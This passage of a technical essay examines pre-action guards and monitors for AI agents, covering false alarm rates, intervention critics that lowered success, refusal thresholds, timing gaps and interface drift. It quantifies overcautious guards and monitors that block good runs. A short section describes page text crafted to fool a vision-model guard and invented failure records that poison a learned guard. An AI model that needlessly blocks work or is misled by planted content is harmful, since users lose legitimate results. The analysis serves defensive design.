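In the first case, the guard helps even though more than half of its refusals are mistaken. A correct refusal gains 0.5 successes on average and a mistaken one loses only 0.2, so the guard raises total successes as long as more than 2 in 7 refusals (29%) are correct. Monitors with this many mistaken alarms are common. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors were on safe runs. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm.

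### Twenty checks on one procedure

A long procedure may have a guard on every step. If n guards each block a share f of good runs, independently of one another, the share of good runs that at least one guard blocks is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Each guard looks nearly harmless when tested alone, but twenty guards with a false alarm rate of 2% each would interrupt 33% of the runs that would have gone well, assuming their false alarms are independent. Under the same assumption, at the 10.0% rate that Althoubi measured for shell commands, seven valid commands in a row would more likely than not set off at least one false alarm.

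If the fallback repairs four out of five blocked steps and the procedure then continues, the twenty guards still lose about 8% of good runs. Keeping the share of interrupted runs below 5% would require each guard to have a false alarm rate of at most 0.26%. By the rule of three, showing that a single guard meets that limit would take about 1,170 successes without a false alarm.

The independence assumption may be too pessimistic. If all twenty guards misfire on the same slow pages, the total could be as low as 2%. The simplest way to find out is to replay whole successful runs with every guard switched on and count the runs in which any guard fires.

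Language models that check every step can raise false alarms on most good runs. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested several as auditors of teams of agents and reports false alarm rates on good runs of 85.8% for GPT-4.1 and 68.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 2.4% for a small model trained for the job. A false alarm rate of about 18% per step would be enough to produce GPT-4.1's result over ten steps.

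Another option is to control the error rate of the whole run directly. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), each check feeds a statistical betting rule, and the system intervenes when the rule's stopping condition is met. The method has guarantees on false interventions and on detection, but they don't cover how an intervention affects the rest of the run. Those effects caused the problem in the next experiment.

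### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads a run in progress and predicts whether it will fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one about 94% of the time. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

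When the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's last action and let it try again. "Append" kept the action and added a warning that the run might fail. The team tested each method with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, four settings in total, and allowed up to three interventions per run.

The agents worked on HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), GAIA (varied tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation).

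| Benchmark and model | Success without the critic | Range over the four settings |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
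| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even in the best setting for each model, the effect on HotPotQA ranged from none (GLM-4.7) to a 26-point drop (MiniMax-M2.1). The only clear gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B failed more than 90% of the time without help.

All the losses on HotPotQA came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. In one example, the agent immediately identified "gweilo" as the Cantonese slang term for a Westerner. After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question required. MiniMax-M2.1 often kept retrying until it ran out of steps, and the share of its runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

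The timing of the alarms made little difference. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 51% with the critic and 49% when the system intervened at random equally often. Vasudev and colleagues also tried six alarm thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9. The best gave 54%, still below the 57% the model scored without any critic.

A perfect critic would not have helped much either. When the team counted only interventions in runs that would otherwise have failed, the gain on HotPotQA was between 4.0 and 7.7 points. A perfect critic has t = 1 and f = 0, which reduces the formula to (1 − p)a. The fallback therefore rescued only 11% to 18% of the failures. Advice to "reconsider your approach" doesn't tell the agent what to do differently. Liu and colleagues saw the same weakness in ReUseIt, whose checks helped little without learned fallbacks.

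The critic interrupted agents that had no stored procedure, so its numbers don't apply directly to guards. A guard that names a specific obstacle and comes with a tested repair should have a higher *a*. Handing the task to a stronger model can also raise *a*. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate computers, which caught only 49.3% of failures at a false alarm rate of 10%. The system passed the flagged tasks, about a quarter of the total, to a stronger model, which raised its mean score by 3.9 points.

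### Catching failures that nobody can fix

In the formula, *a* is the fallback's success rate on the failures that the guard catches, and these may be harder to fix than the ones it misses. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates this with an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, where an agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A predictor that only distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.90 at predicting failure.

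Suppose the agent starts over whenever this predictor raises an alarm. The predictor catches 90% of the failures and blocks only 10% of the good runs, which sounds excellent. But a fresh attempt at a hard task succeeds only 10% of the time, so a and b are both 0.1 and the net change is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Real predictors for coding agents have a similar problem. Shi and Assunção computed a difficulty score for each task from how many other models had failed it. This score reached an AUROC of 0.92 without using any information from the run. Predictors that used the run reached about 0.62, and they added nothing measurable once difficulty and the model's identity were known. Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic on only 21 held-out tasks, so part of its 0.94 may also have come from recognizing hard tasks.

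Blocking the agent after a real error can also be a mistake, because agents often correct themselves. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labeled 1,403 errors in runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, although the share was only a third on one set of web tasks. An agent that recovers may still fail the task, but recovery is common enough that an error alone is a poor reason to stop a run.

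### A pilot with fifty tasks

Since the effect is hard to predict, Vasudev and colleagues propose a small test before deployment. Run 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. Let R be the share of failures that it turns into successes, and D the share of successes that it turns into failures. For a guard, R is ta and D is f(1 − b). The intervention helps when the failure rate is higher than

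D / (R + D).

In the ALFWorld pilot, R was 12% and D was 56%, so the failure rate had to exceed 82% for a guard to help more than it hurt. The failure rate was 89%, and the full test on 202 tasks then showed a gain of 2.8 points in the best setting.

Within a single pilot, this condition is true exactly when the success rate went up, so checking it adds nothing to comparing the two rates. Separating R from D also shows when the intervention would stop helping. On ALFWorld, that would happen once the agent succeeded in more than 18% of its runs, if R and D stayed the same.

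R and D may not stay the same on other tasks. Pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, Qwen-3-8B had R = 17% and D = 22%. For HotPotQA alone, these rates predict a loss of about 5 points, and the actual losses were between 2 and 7 points. For GAIA, they predict a gain of nearly 10 points, but the agent lost between 4 and 10 points. The pooled counts for MiniMax-M2.1 are also hard to reconcile with its results, because 61 rescues and 62 losses would have left its success rate almost unchanged.

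Fifty tasks are enough to detect a 26-point collapse, which would affect 13 of them. They are too few to detect the 2.2-point gain in the first example, which amounts to about one task, and random variation between runs makes such a small gain even harder to detect.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, largely removed this variation. They paused an agent in ALFWorld and continued from the same state twice, once with an extra look at its surroundings and once without. In 93 runs where the agent's information was already correct and it would have succeeded, the extra look caused 6 failures, which gives a direct estimate of 1 − b of about 6.5% for a very mild fallback. In 106 runs where the agent's information was outdated, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes but made 10 runs fail that would have succeeded.

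Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to predict the agent's chances of success with and without the extra look. In 300 new runs, it produced 11 rescues and 2 losses. A detector that checked only for wrong information, and intervened about as often, produced 6 rescues and no losses. The success rates differed by one percentage point, which could be due to chance, so the benefit of predicting the fallback's effect is plausible but unproven.

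### Payments and page reloads

A success rate counts all failures equally, even though a payment to the wrong account is far worse than an unpaid invoice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers how to make decisions when some errors are worse than others. For a guard, the harm from each kind of error determines how likely failure must be before the agent should refuse.

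Let q be the predicted probability that the procedure would fail from the current state. Let V be the value of completing the task, H the extra harm if the procedure goes wrong, and c the cost of using the fallback. Assume that a failed fallback leaves the task undone but causes no other harm. Running the procedure is then worth (1 − q)V − qH on average, and refusing is worth qaV + (1 − q)bV − c. Refusing is better when

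q > [(1 − b)V + c] / [(1 − b + a)V + H].

When H and c are zero, this gives the 29% from the first example. If the fallback always succeeds, it simplifies to c / (V + H), which is the earlier rule for checks that give no answer, with V + H as the cost L. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this ratio is the best threshold for an agent that can hand a decision to a person, as long as the agent's probabilities are accurate.

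The table applies the rule to three steps, again with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. The costs are invented and measured in minutes of someone's time.

| Step | V | H | c | Refuse if the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reload a page | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | Never refuse |
| Submit an expense claim | 10 | 60 | 5 | 10% |
| Make an irreversible payment | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

Preventing one failure is worth about 140 false alarms for the payment and about nine for the claim. For the reload, the fallback takes more time than the failure, so even a perfectly accurate guard would waste time.

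The low threshold for payments is hard to use. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 0.7% takes about 430 payments without a failure. An agent with forty recorded runs can't show that, however good its guard is, so it should ask a person.

The threshold also requires accurate probabilities, and agents' own estimates are unreliable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence agents stated during a run did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A designer can instead choose the cutoff with the lowest total penalty on past runs, as *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does for robots. When the penalty for errors was low, the best policy there accepted every prediction. When an error was penalized 20 times as heavily as a deferral, the best policy deferred whenever the uncertainty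 score exceeded 0.236.

When the tradeoff is left to the model, results vary widely between models. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as asking, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. The designer still has to supply both costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) notes that the probability doesn't determine a threshold unless the costs of a false alarm and a miss are both known.

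### Time and tokens

The agent spends resources on a check in every run, including runs where nothing is wrong. If each check uses resources worth k and, in a fraction g of runs, prevents a loss of L, it is worth running only when k is less than gL.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports the time and tokens used by a checker for coding agents. Before an action runs, the checker works out which files and software packages the action needs and looks for them. A check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and no tokens. Language models doing the same job took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds and used 1,900 to 19,200 tokens per action.

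The agent used a median of 22,400 tokens to recover from an action with a missing file or package. In one live test, the checker raised 50 warnings in 3,829 actions, or 1.3%. If every warning prevented a typical recovery, checking would save an average of about 290 tokens per action. Even the language model that used the fewest tokens in the comparison would use more than six times that per check. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different runs. It also leaves out any harm that a check might prevent, so a 1,900-token model call can still be well worth making before an irreversible payment.

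Checks that use little compute can be worthwhile even if they don't raise the success rate. On 79 tasks in which Shan and colleagues' checker found a problem, the agent solved 48 with or without it, but blocking the faulty actions cut the agent's time by 15.8% and its tokens by 11.8%. FailFast, a system that stops unpromising runs and restarts them, also reduced token use, by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). Shi and Assunção note that its restarts added only 0.2 points to the success rate.

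## Which failures can a check made beforehand not catch?

A guard can correctly test every condition it includes and still admit a run that fails, because the failure may come from a condition it doesn't test. Adding conditions helps, but nobody can list them all. AI researchers call this the *qualification problem*. The standard example, from McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980), is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are in place, intact and the right size for each other. Anyone can keep adding requirements, such as a hull without leaks.

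McCarthy proposed a rule of reasoning that lets a program assume it knows all the relevant facts. He called the resulting conclusions conjectures. A program can act on them immediately or first look for more facts that might change the plan. An agent that submits a claim because all its guards have passed is acting on such a conjecture.

A guard learned from failures starts with even fewer causes to check for, because it can include only those that have already spoiled a recorded run and gave a sign the agent could see beforehand. A cause that affects 2% of claims has a 45% chance of not appearing in any of forty claims.

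The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough chance that the next run will reveal a new cause of failure. It is the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. Suppose the four failures without a banner came from two expired logins, one timeout and one wrong exchange rate. Two causes occurred once in 40 runs, so about 5% of future claims would fail for a new reason, and better guards against the known causes would not change that.

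### A limit that only the server knows

Suppose the finance department limits each employee's travel claims to 2,000 euros a month. The server applies the limit overnight, and no page shows how much is left. A claim over the limit looks the same as any other, so even after hundreds of failures the agent could not find anything visible that predicts which claims will fail. It could add up the employee's earlier claims, but it would miss any that the employee filed by hand.

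Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested guards against hidden causes of this kind using sixteen database operations, such as granting a role or adding workers to an overloaded job. The guard checked each operation's list of conditions at the moment of the write. The researchers then created five hazards that the lists left out, including an exhausted worker quota. The guard admitted all five in every one of 20 trials.

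A cruder guard, the *version check*, blocked more of the hazards, three out of five. It compares a record's version number with the number it had when the agent read it, and blocks the action if anything in the record has changed, so it needs no list of causes. It missed the exhausted quota and one other hazard because those changes were in other tables. It also blocked 80% of harmless changes, whereas the guard with listed conditions blocked none.

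A guard can miss a failure when the agent's own tools give it wrong or incomplete information. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures (26.3%) to screen evidence that was nonexistent, out of date or not tied to the live target. In one desktop agent, a tool always reported a display of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. A guard that relied on that tool would not detect a display of any other size.

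The best remedy is to make the hidden fact visible, for example by having the portal show the remaining allowance. If the portal's owner won't do that, the agent can only check the result afterwards.

### A dialog that opens halfway through

When the agent starts the expenses procedure, nothing covers the form. While it is entering the amount, the portal opens a dialog warning that the session will soon expire. A guard on the whole procedure has already passed by then. A guard on each step would catch the dialog, unless it opens after that step's check, while the model is still choosing where to click.

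A program that watches the screen continuously can cover those moments too. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, built one around a small model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model checks a fixed set of conditions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target of the next click is still there. Depending on the results, the system interrupts the agent's reasoning, discards a planned action, or tells the agent that the page has finished loading.

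On 49 tasks with changing web pages, the watcher raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. A simpler method, which compares pixels once before each click, lowered it to 33.3% because it couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that affected the click. These differences may be partly noise, since the ordinary agent's fixed waiting time also scored 33.3% when Su and colleagues rebuilt it in their own controller. The effect on individual clicks is clearer. The rule that discards outdated actions reduced the share of targeted actions whose target had already changed from 15.9% to 3.6%.

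### The gap between the check and the action

Suppose the guard for step 4 finds one attachment in the list and an enabled submit button. While the model is generating its click, the portal's virus scanner removes the receipt. The guard's result was correct but no longer holds by the time the click arrives. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name, but between the two steps someone makes the name point to a different file.

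Language models make the gap between observing the screen and acting on it long. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action over ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2. Su and colleagues estimate that an ordinary desktop agent took 17.4% of its steps based on a screen that was already out of date.

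Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study of the problem in language-model agents. It examined 66 office tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged, so a change between the calls could do harm. This count does not show how often such harm occurs.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-source agents on 14 web tasks in which the page changed after the agent observed it but before the agent acted. Every agent failed on at least one type of change. Three agents, which identified buttons by their place in the page's structure instead of by screen position, handled pop-ups and buttons that had moved, but they still failed when the facts behind a decision changed. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost at most $600, and the price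 rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning.

Slow responses don't explain everything. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which timing can spoil an action:

- Missed: the evidence disappears before the agent sees it.
- Stale: newer evidence is available, but the agent decides on the basis of older evidence.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives.
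- Late: the action arrives after the deadline.

Checking again just before the agent acts helps when its decision is based on outdated information. In a task where the agent had to click a moving balloon, updating the click to the balloon's latest observed position raised success from 0% to 100%, with no change in the model's response time. Such a check can't fix an action that comes too late, which requires a faster agent.

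### Checking again, or checking and acting at once

The simplest defense is to repeat the check just before the action. Jiang and colleagues recorded every relevant change to the page while the agent was planning and canceled the action if there had been any. Their test agent failed in all 14 cases without this defense, but took no outdated action in any of them with it. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect.

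The repeated check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. If harmful changes occur at random once a minute on average, the chance of one occurring during a 6.51-second gap is about 10%, compared with about 0.2% for a 0.13-second gap. But canceling an action doesn't complete the task, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also trigger the alarm. If the layout has changed, the system in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) blocks the click and sends a new screenshot so that the model can choose again.

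The gap closes completely only when the check and the action are one operation. A database can do this with a conditional write, such as "mark this claim as submitted if it still lists one attachment". Zheng and colleagues compared several designs by making a change between the check and the write.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
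| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version check inside the write | 0% | 80% |
| Listed conditions inside the write | 0% | 0% |

The separate check missed all five harmful situations among the eleven scripted ones. It did far better when the changes came at random times. With up to sixteen other programs altering the records, it allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing without a check reached 66.0% in one setting. For ordinary accidents, then, a check immediately before the action provides nearly all the benefit. Combining the check and the action in a single operation is worth the extra engineering when the action is irreversible or somebody might time a change deliberately.

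In one design of the guard, models had to state which version of the record they had read, and 4.9% of their decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often gave a different version number from the one they had seen, and that number sometimes matched the record's new version. When the surrounding program kept track of the version number instead, there were no unsafe writes on the listed conditions.

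A check made beforehand can also miss failures when its condition involves more than one record. Deleting a file, for example, is safe only if nothing else refers to it. Zheng and colleagues made the deletion command check the table of references first. This worked if the reference was already in the table, but in all 100 trials where another program was adding one at the same moment, the command deleted a file that was still in use. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock first.

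An agent that clicks through a web page has no conditional write. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers offer one, so that an agent could submit a click with the condition under which it should count. Lilienthal and Hong instead merge two tools into one, so that the model doesn't have to run between them. This shortened the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Merging the tools, together with a rewritten prompt and an automatic monitor, reduced the share of runs with an exposed sequence from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five.

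The system also needs to tell the agent why it blocked an action. Zheng and colleagues showed models a refusal in cases where no retry was safe. Models told only that the version had changed, and shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried 48.2% of the time. Models told which condition had failed and the current value retried 1.6% of the time.

### The wrong procedure, with every condition satisfied

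Guards that only check whether the page is ready for a procedure can't detect that the agent has chosen the wrong procedure for the request. Suppose an employee asks the agent to correct the amount on last week's taxi claim, and the agent retrieves the procedure for filing a new claim. The form is open, the receipt has uploaded, and the submit button is enabled, so every guard passes. The agent submits the form, and the portal now holds two claims for the same ride.

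*Demystifying Agent Skills* still has the best figure on how often something like this happens. It reports that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills, compared with 0.8% of matched runs without skills and 0.4% when agents had cleaned-up traces instead. A language model assigned these labels, and agents without skills had no skill guidance to misapply, so the 0.8% may be labeling error. The 10.0% also includes cases where agents used a suitable skill badly, so the part due to wrong choices is unknown.

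Similar skills make a wrong choice more likely. When a text-similarity search looked for the right skill among 100, its top result was correct 84.1% of the time if the others were random and 53.4% if they were similar. But agents with access to all 100 skills succeeded only slightly less often when the others were similar (39.6% of runs) than when they were random (41.9%), perhaps because a related skill often contains useful steps. This small drop is less reassuring for the expenses portal, where running the wrong procedure creates a claim that somebody has to find and remove.

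A guard can catch some of these mistakes if it also tests the request. The condition "The portal has no claim with this date and amount" would have prevented the duplicate, and a script can check it. A model has to read the message to check the condition "The employee wants a new claim".

### When somebody wants the guard to be wrong

The failures described so far are accidental, but someone may also design a page to mislead a guard. A vision model that judges whether "the form looks complete" reads everything on the screen, including other people's text, so a receipt or a comment could contain wording meant to make the model answer yes. It is safer to have code check whatever it can, to show the model only the part of the screen it needs, and to confirm important facts with a source that the text's author doesn't control.

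Checks that don't use a model also miss some failures. Xu's defense, the pixel comparison that Su and colleagues later tested, also looks for changes elsewhere on the screen and for suspicious new windows. It stopped the agent's action in all 180 trials with visible interference, but in almost none of the 45 trials where the change left no visible trace. It raised no false alarms in 30 normal trials, though by the rule of three the false alarm rate could still be as high as 10%. The desktop in those trials also changed much less than the web pages on which the method lowered the success rate.

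False failure records can instead make a guard block good runs. Suppose two of the agent's 28 successful claims had a receipt from one taxi company, and none of the failures did. Somebody then adds six invented failures with such receipts. The predicate "has a receipt from this company" now holds in 6 of 18 failures (33%) and 2 of 28 successes (7%), and the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 50 percentage points. The predicate passes the significance filter, and the agent starts refusing that company's receipts. With five false records, the interval would include zero and the predicate would fail the filter.

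A guard like this also prevents its own correction, because the agent no longer files the claims that would prove the guard wrong. The closest measurement is of missing outcome labels rather than false ones. In one setting in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, a model wrote skills from three successful traces and two failed ones. Agents with these skills succeeded in 74.6% of runs when the traces were labeled as successes or failures, and in 40.0% when they were not. Agents without skills succeeded in 50.0%.

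A few records are enough to create a guard, so the agent should note each record's source and count only failures it can confirm independently. It can also limit how much any single account or website contributes, and occasionally run a blocked procedure in a test copy.

### Checking the result and undoing the damage

A postcondition check can detect a failure without identifying its cause. Nobody can list everything that could spoil a claim, but the check only has to test whether the portal holds exactly one claim, with the right amount and the right receipt. It would reveal the exceeded limit, once the server has applied it, and the receipt that the virus scanner removed. It would also reveal the duplicate claim, as long as the check is based on the employee's request and not on the procedure's own success criterion.

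Checking the result matters most when the agent doesn't know whether an action worked. If the portal times out after the agent clicks "submit", the claim may or may not have gone in, and clicking again may create a second one. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), an agent looked for the intended effect before any retry. The simulated task was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, with frequent faults. Checking first raised the success rate from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20%. These figures come from 25 runs per method, and the formal success criterion covers only the account, so a run with two welcome messages can still count as a success.

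Some duplicates can still occur because a new record may take time to appear. An agent that looks too early will conclude that the action failed and repeat it. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let the check return "unknown", in which case the agent waits and looks again. They also attach an *idempotency key* to each action. This label stays the same on every retry, so a server that supports such keys can ignore repeats.

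When a postcondition check finds a mistake, the agent may be able to undo it, for example by withdrawing the claim before anyone approves it. Engineers plan for this by pairing each step with an action that reverses it. *Atomix* (2026) adapts this method to agents and adds rules for when the effect of a tool call may become permanent. It can leave the tools unchanged, but every call has to pass through its adapters.

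Undoing a step is itself an action that can fail, and it doesn't erase everything that happened in between. For example, withdrawing a claim doesn't recall the email the portal already sent to the manager. For a step like submitting a claim, the agent can save a draft and check it against the request before submitting it.

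## How does an interface change make a guard wrong?

A guard can work well for months and then start giving wrong answers because the website has changed. Such a change is called drift, and a guard is stale when drift means its verdicts no longer predict the outcome. Suppose the company redesigns its expenses portal over a weekend. On Monday, the agent has the same procedure and guards, but the pages are different.

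### Four cases after the redesign

The procedure may break while the guard still passes. For example, the new portal might add a confirmation page, so that clicking "submit" no longer files the claim. The receipt is in the list and the button is enabled, so the guard for step 4 passes, but the claim never reaches the accounts department and no error is raised. If the redesign had instead added a required field, such as a cost center, the portal would have rejected the form with a message, which would at least have alerted the agent to the problem.

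An interface change can also make the guard block a procedure that still works. Suppose the new portal shortens long file names in the attachments list. The guard compares the full name with the shortened one, finds no match and blocks a claim that was ready.

In the third case, the agent can't evaluate the guard because the element it checks is gone. For example, thumbnails of the receipts may have replaced the attachments list. A script that tries to read the missing list may crash, which is easy to notice. But many scripts search the page and get an empty result instead of an error, and the guard's output then depends on how the predicate is worded. "The file name is in the list" becomes false, so the guard refuses every claim. "No banner covers the form" becomes true if the banner has a new name in the page's code, so the guard admits every claim even while the banner covers the form.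 Guards that test for presence therefore tend to raise false alarms, while guards that test for absence tend to miss failures.

Finally, the portal's owner may fix the defect that prompted the guard, for example by letting clicks pass through the banner to the form. A vision model will still correctly detect that a banner covers the form, but the banner will no longer predict failure. If it appears in nine of the next forty claims, as it did in the first forty, all nine refusals will be false alarms. With a fallback that completes four out of five good claims, the guard will cause about two of the nine to fail. If the fallback only closes the banner, the guard will waste a few seconds each time.

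| Change to the portal | Procedure | Guard | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New confirmation page | Fails | Passes | Only if a later step fails |
| Shortened file names | Works | Refuses | No, just a refusal |
| Attachments list replaced | Works or fails | Has nothing to read | Only if the script doesn't treat "not found" as an answer |
| Banner fixed | Works | Refuses | No, just a refusal |

Most of these cases go unnoticed. The two kinds of needless refusal look like correct refusals in the agent's records, so the only clue may be that refusals have become more common. When the guard passes and the procedure fails, the agent may get no sign that anything went wrong. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) reports that an outdated skill for a software repository may leave no error log. Agents are also poor at spotting these failures. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents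 flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

An interface change can also break a guard and its procedure together. If both find the submit button by the same internal name and the redesign changes that name, the guard blocks a procedure that would have failed. The guard is correct, although nobody wrote it to detect a name change. This is a reason to have the guard find an element the same way as the step it protects.

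### What breaks recorded web tests

Software testers have studied the same problem for much longer. A recorded web test resembles a learned procedure because a tool records a person's clicks and typing, then replays them on later versions of the site. Each step contains a *locator*, an instruction for finding an element on the page, such as "the field with the ID `firstname`" or "the third button in the form".

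For *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) recorded tests for eight open-source web applications. She ran each test on the next version of its application, noted what broke, repaired the test and moved on to the version after that. She counted 1,065 breakages over 453 versions.

| Cause | Share of breakages |
|---|---|
| Locator: an attribute such as an ID had changed | 44.5% |
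| Locator: the element had moved in the page's hierarchy | 12.3% |
| Locator: the element's number among similar elements had changed | 10.9% |
| Locator: the visible text had changed | 5.9% |
| A value was missing, no longer valid or not as expected | 15.2% |
| A pop-up had appeared or disappeared | 5.0% |
| The page reloaded at different points | 3.6% |
| The session time limit had changed | 2.6% |

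Locators account for 73.6% of all breakages, but shares of breakages don't show how often each kind of locator fails. Visible text may look durable partly because the recording tool seldom relied on it, and Hammoudi notes that a tool that records differently could produce different proportions.

The count also misses changes that let a test keep running but do the wrong thing, unless a later check catches them. In one of Hammoudi's examples, a developer removes the name field from a form, which shifts the numbering of everything after it. A step that should choose "male" now chooses "female", and the test stops only when an expected warning fails to appear. An agent without a postcondition check would submit the form with the wrong option selected.

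Some of these changes affect the procedure but not the conditions the guard checks. New required inputs caused 5.1% of the breakages, and new pop-ups caused 2.7%. A guard that the agent learned before the change has no predicate for either, so it would probably still pass.

Live commercial websites seem to change even faster. In *Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) turned tasks recorded in mid-2023 into test scripts, one for each of 120 popular sites. In late 2024, all 120 scripts failed, but this overstates the effect of drift because limitations of the testing software contributed to 66 of the failures. The team then repaired each script until it passed at least twice. About six months later, 98 of the 120 (81.7%) failed, which is better evidence of drift because all of them had worked after the repairs.

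Incidental changes to the page caused 50 of the 98 failures, fragile locators caused 24, changed workflows caused 12 and outdated test data caused 5. Some of the incidental changes altered IDs or labels that developers add for testing, which testers usually consider stable.

The team chose the longest script for each site, so the 81.7% failure rate doesn't apply to a single guard. If a script had ten steps that broke independently, that rate would correspond to about a 16% chance of each step breaking within six months. A guard that reads one element may therefore keep working much longer than the whole procedure. But at that rate, a procedure with ten such guards would have less than a one in five chance of keeping them all intact for six months.

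Locators still break in tests written with current frameworks. Santos de Moura and Mehboob (2026), in *ReproBreak*, reproduced 449 locator breaks in four open-source projects whose tests use Cypress or Playwright. They searched only for locator changes, so their data can't show whether locators' share of all test breaks has changed since 2016.

### Tools change behind the same name

An agent that calls tools directly doesn't depend on a page's layout, but tools change too. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes each tool's name, description and *input schema*, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. A guard can check a planned call against this schema, much as Althoubi's verifier checks an option against a program's help text.

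*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Over twelve weeks of monitoring, the share of remotely hosted servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Calling a withdrawn tool or a server that is down at least produces an error, but calling a modified tool may not.

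Modified tools are harder to notice. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared successive releases of 39 servers and found 1,197 changes to input schemas. After 580 of these changes, every old call was still valid, so a stored procedure could keep making the same calls and a guard that checked their format would keep passing. Popular third-party servers had 1,110 changed schemas in 228 pairs of successive releases, while the official reference servers had only 87 in 337 pairs.

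An interface change can give a call a new effect while leaving it valid, so a guard that checks the call's format still passes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes such a change in GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents create code repositories. If a call gives only a name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. A procedure for publishing a project, learned on version 1.3, would therefore publish nothing after the upgrade. The opposite mistake is worse, because a procedure learned on version 1.4 could make private code public after a return to version 1.3.

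That change was visible in the tool's definition, but some are not. The same paper reports that in one release of DBHub, a database server, a call changed data even in read-only mode, and that a later release rejected the same call with no change to the schema. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 59 tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently, although the researchers had fixed each server's version. A different response may be harmless, but it could change the result of a guard that depends on it.

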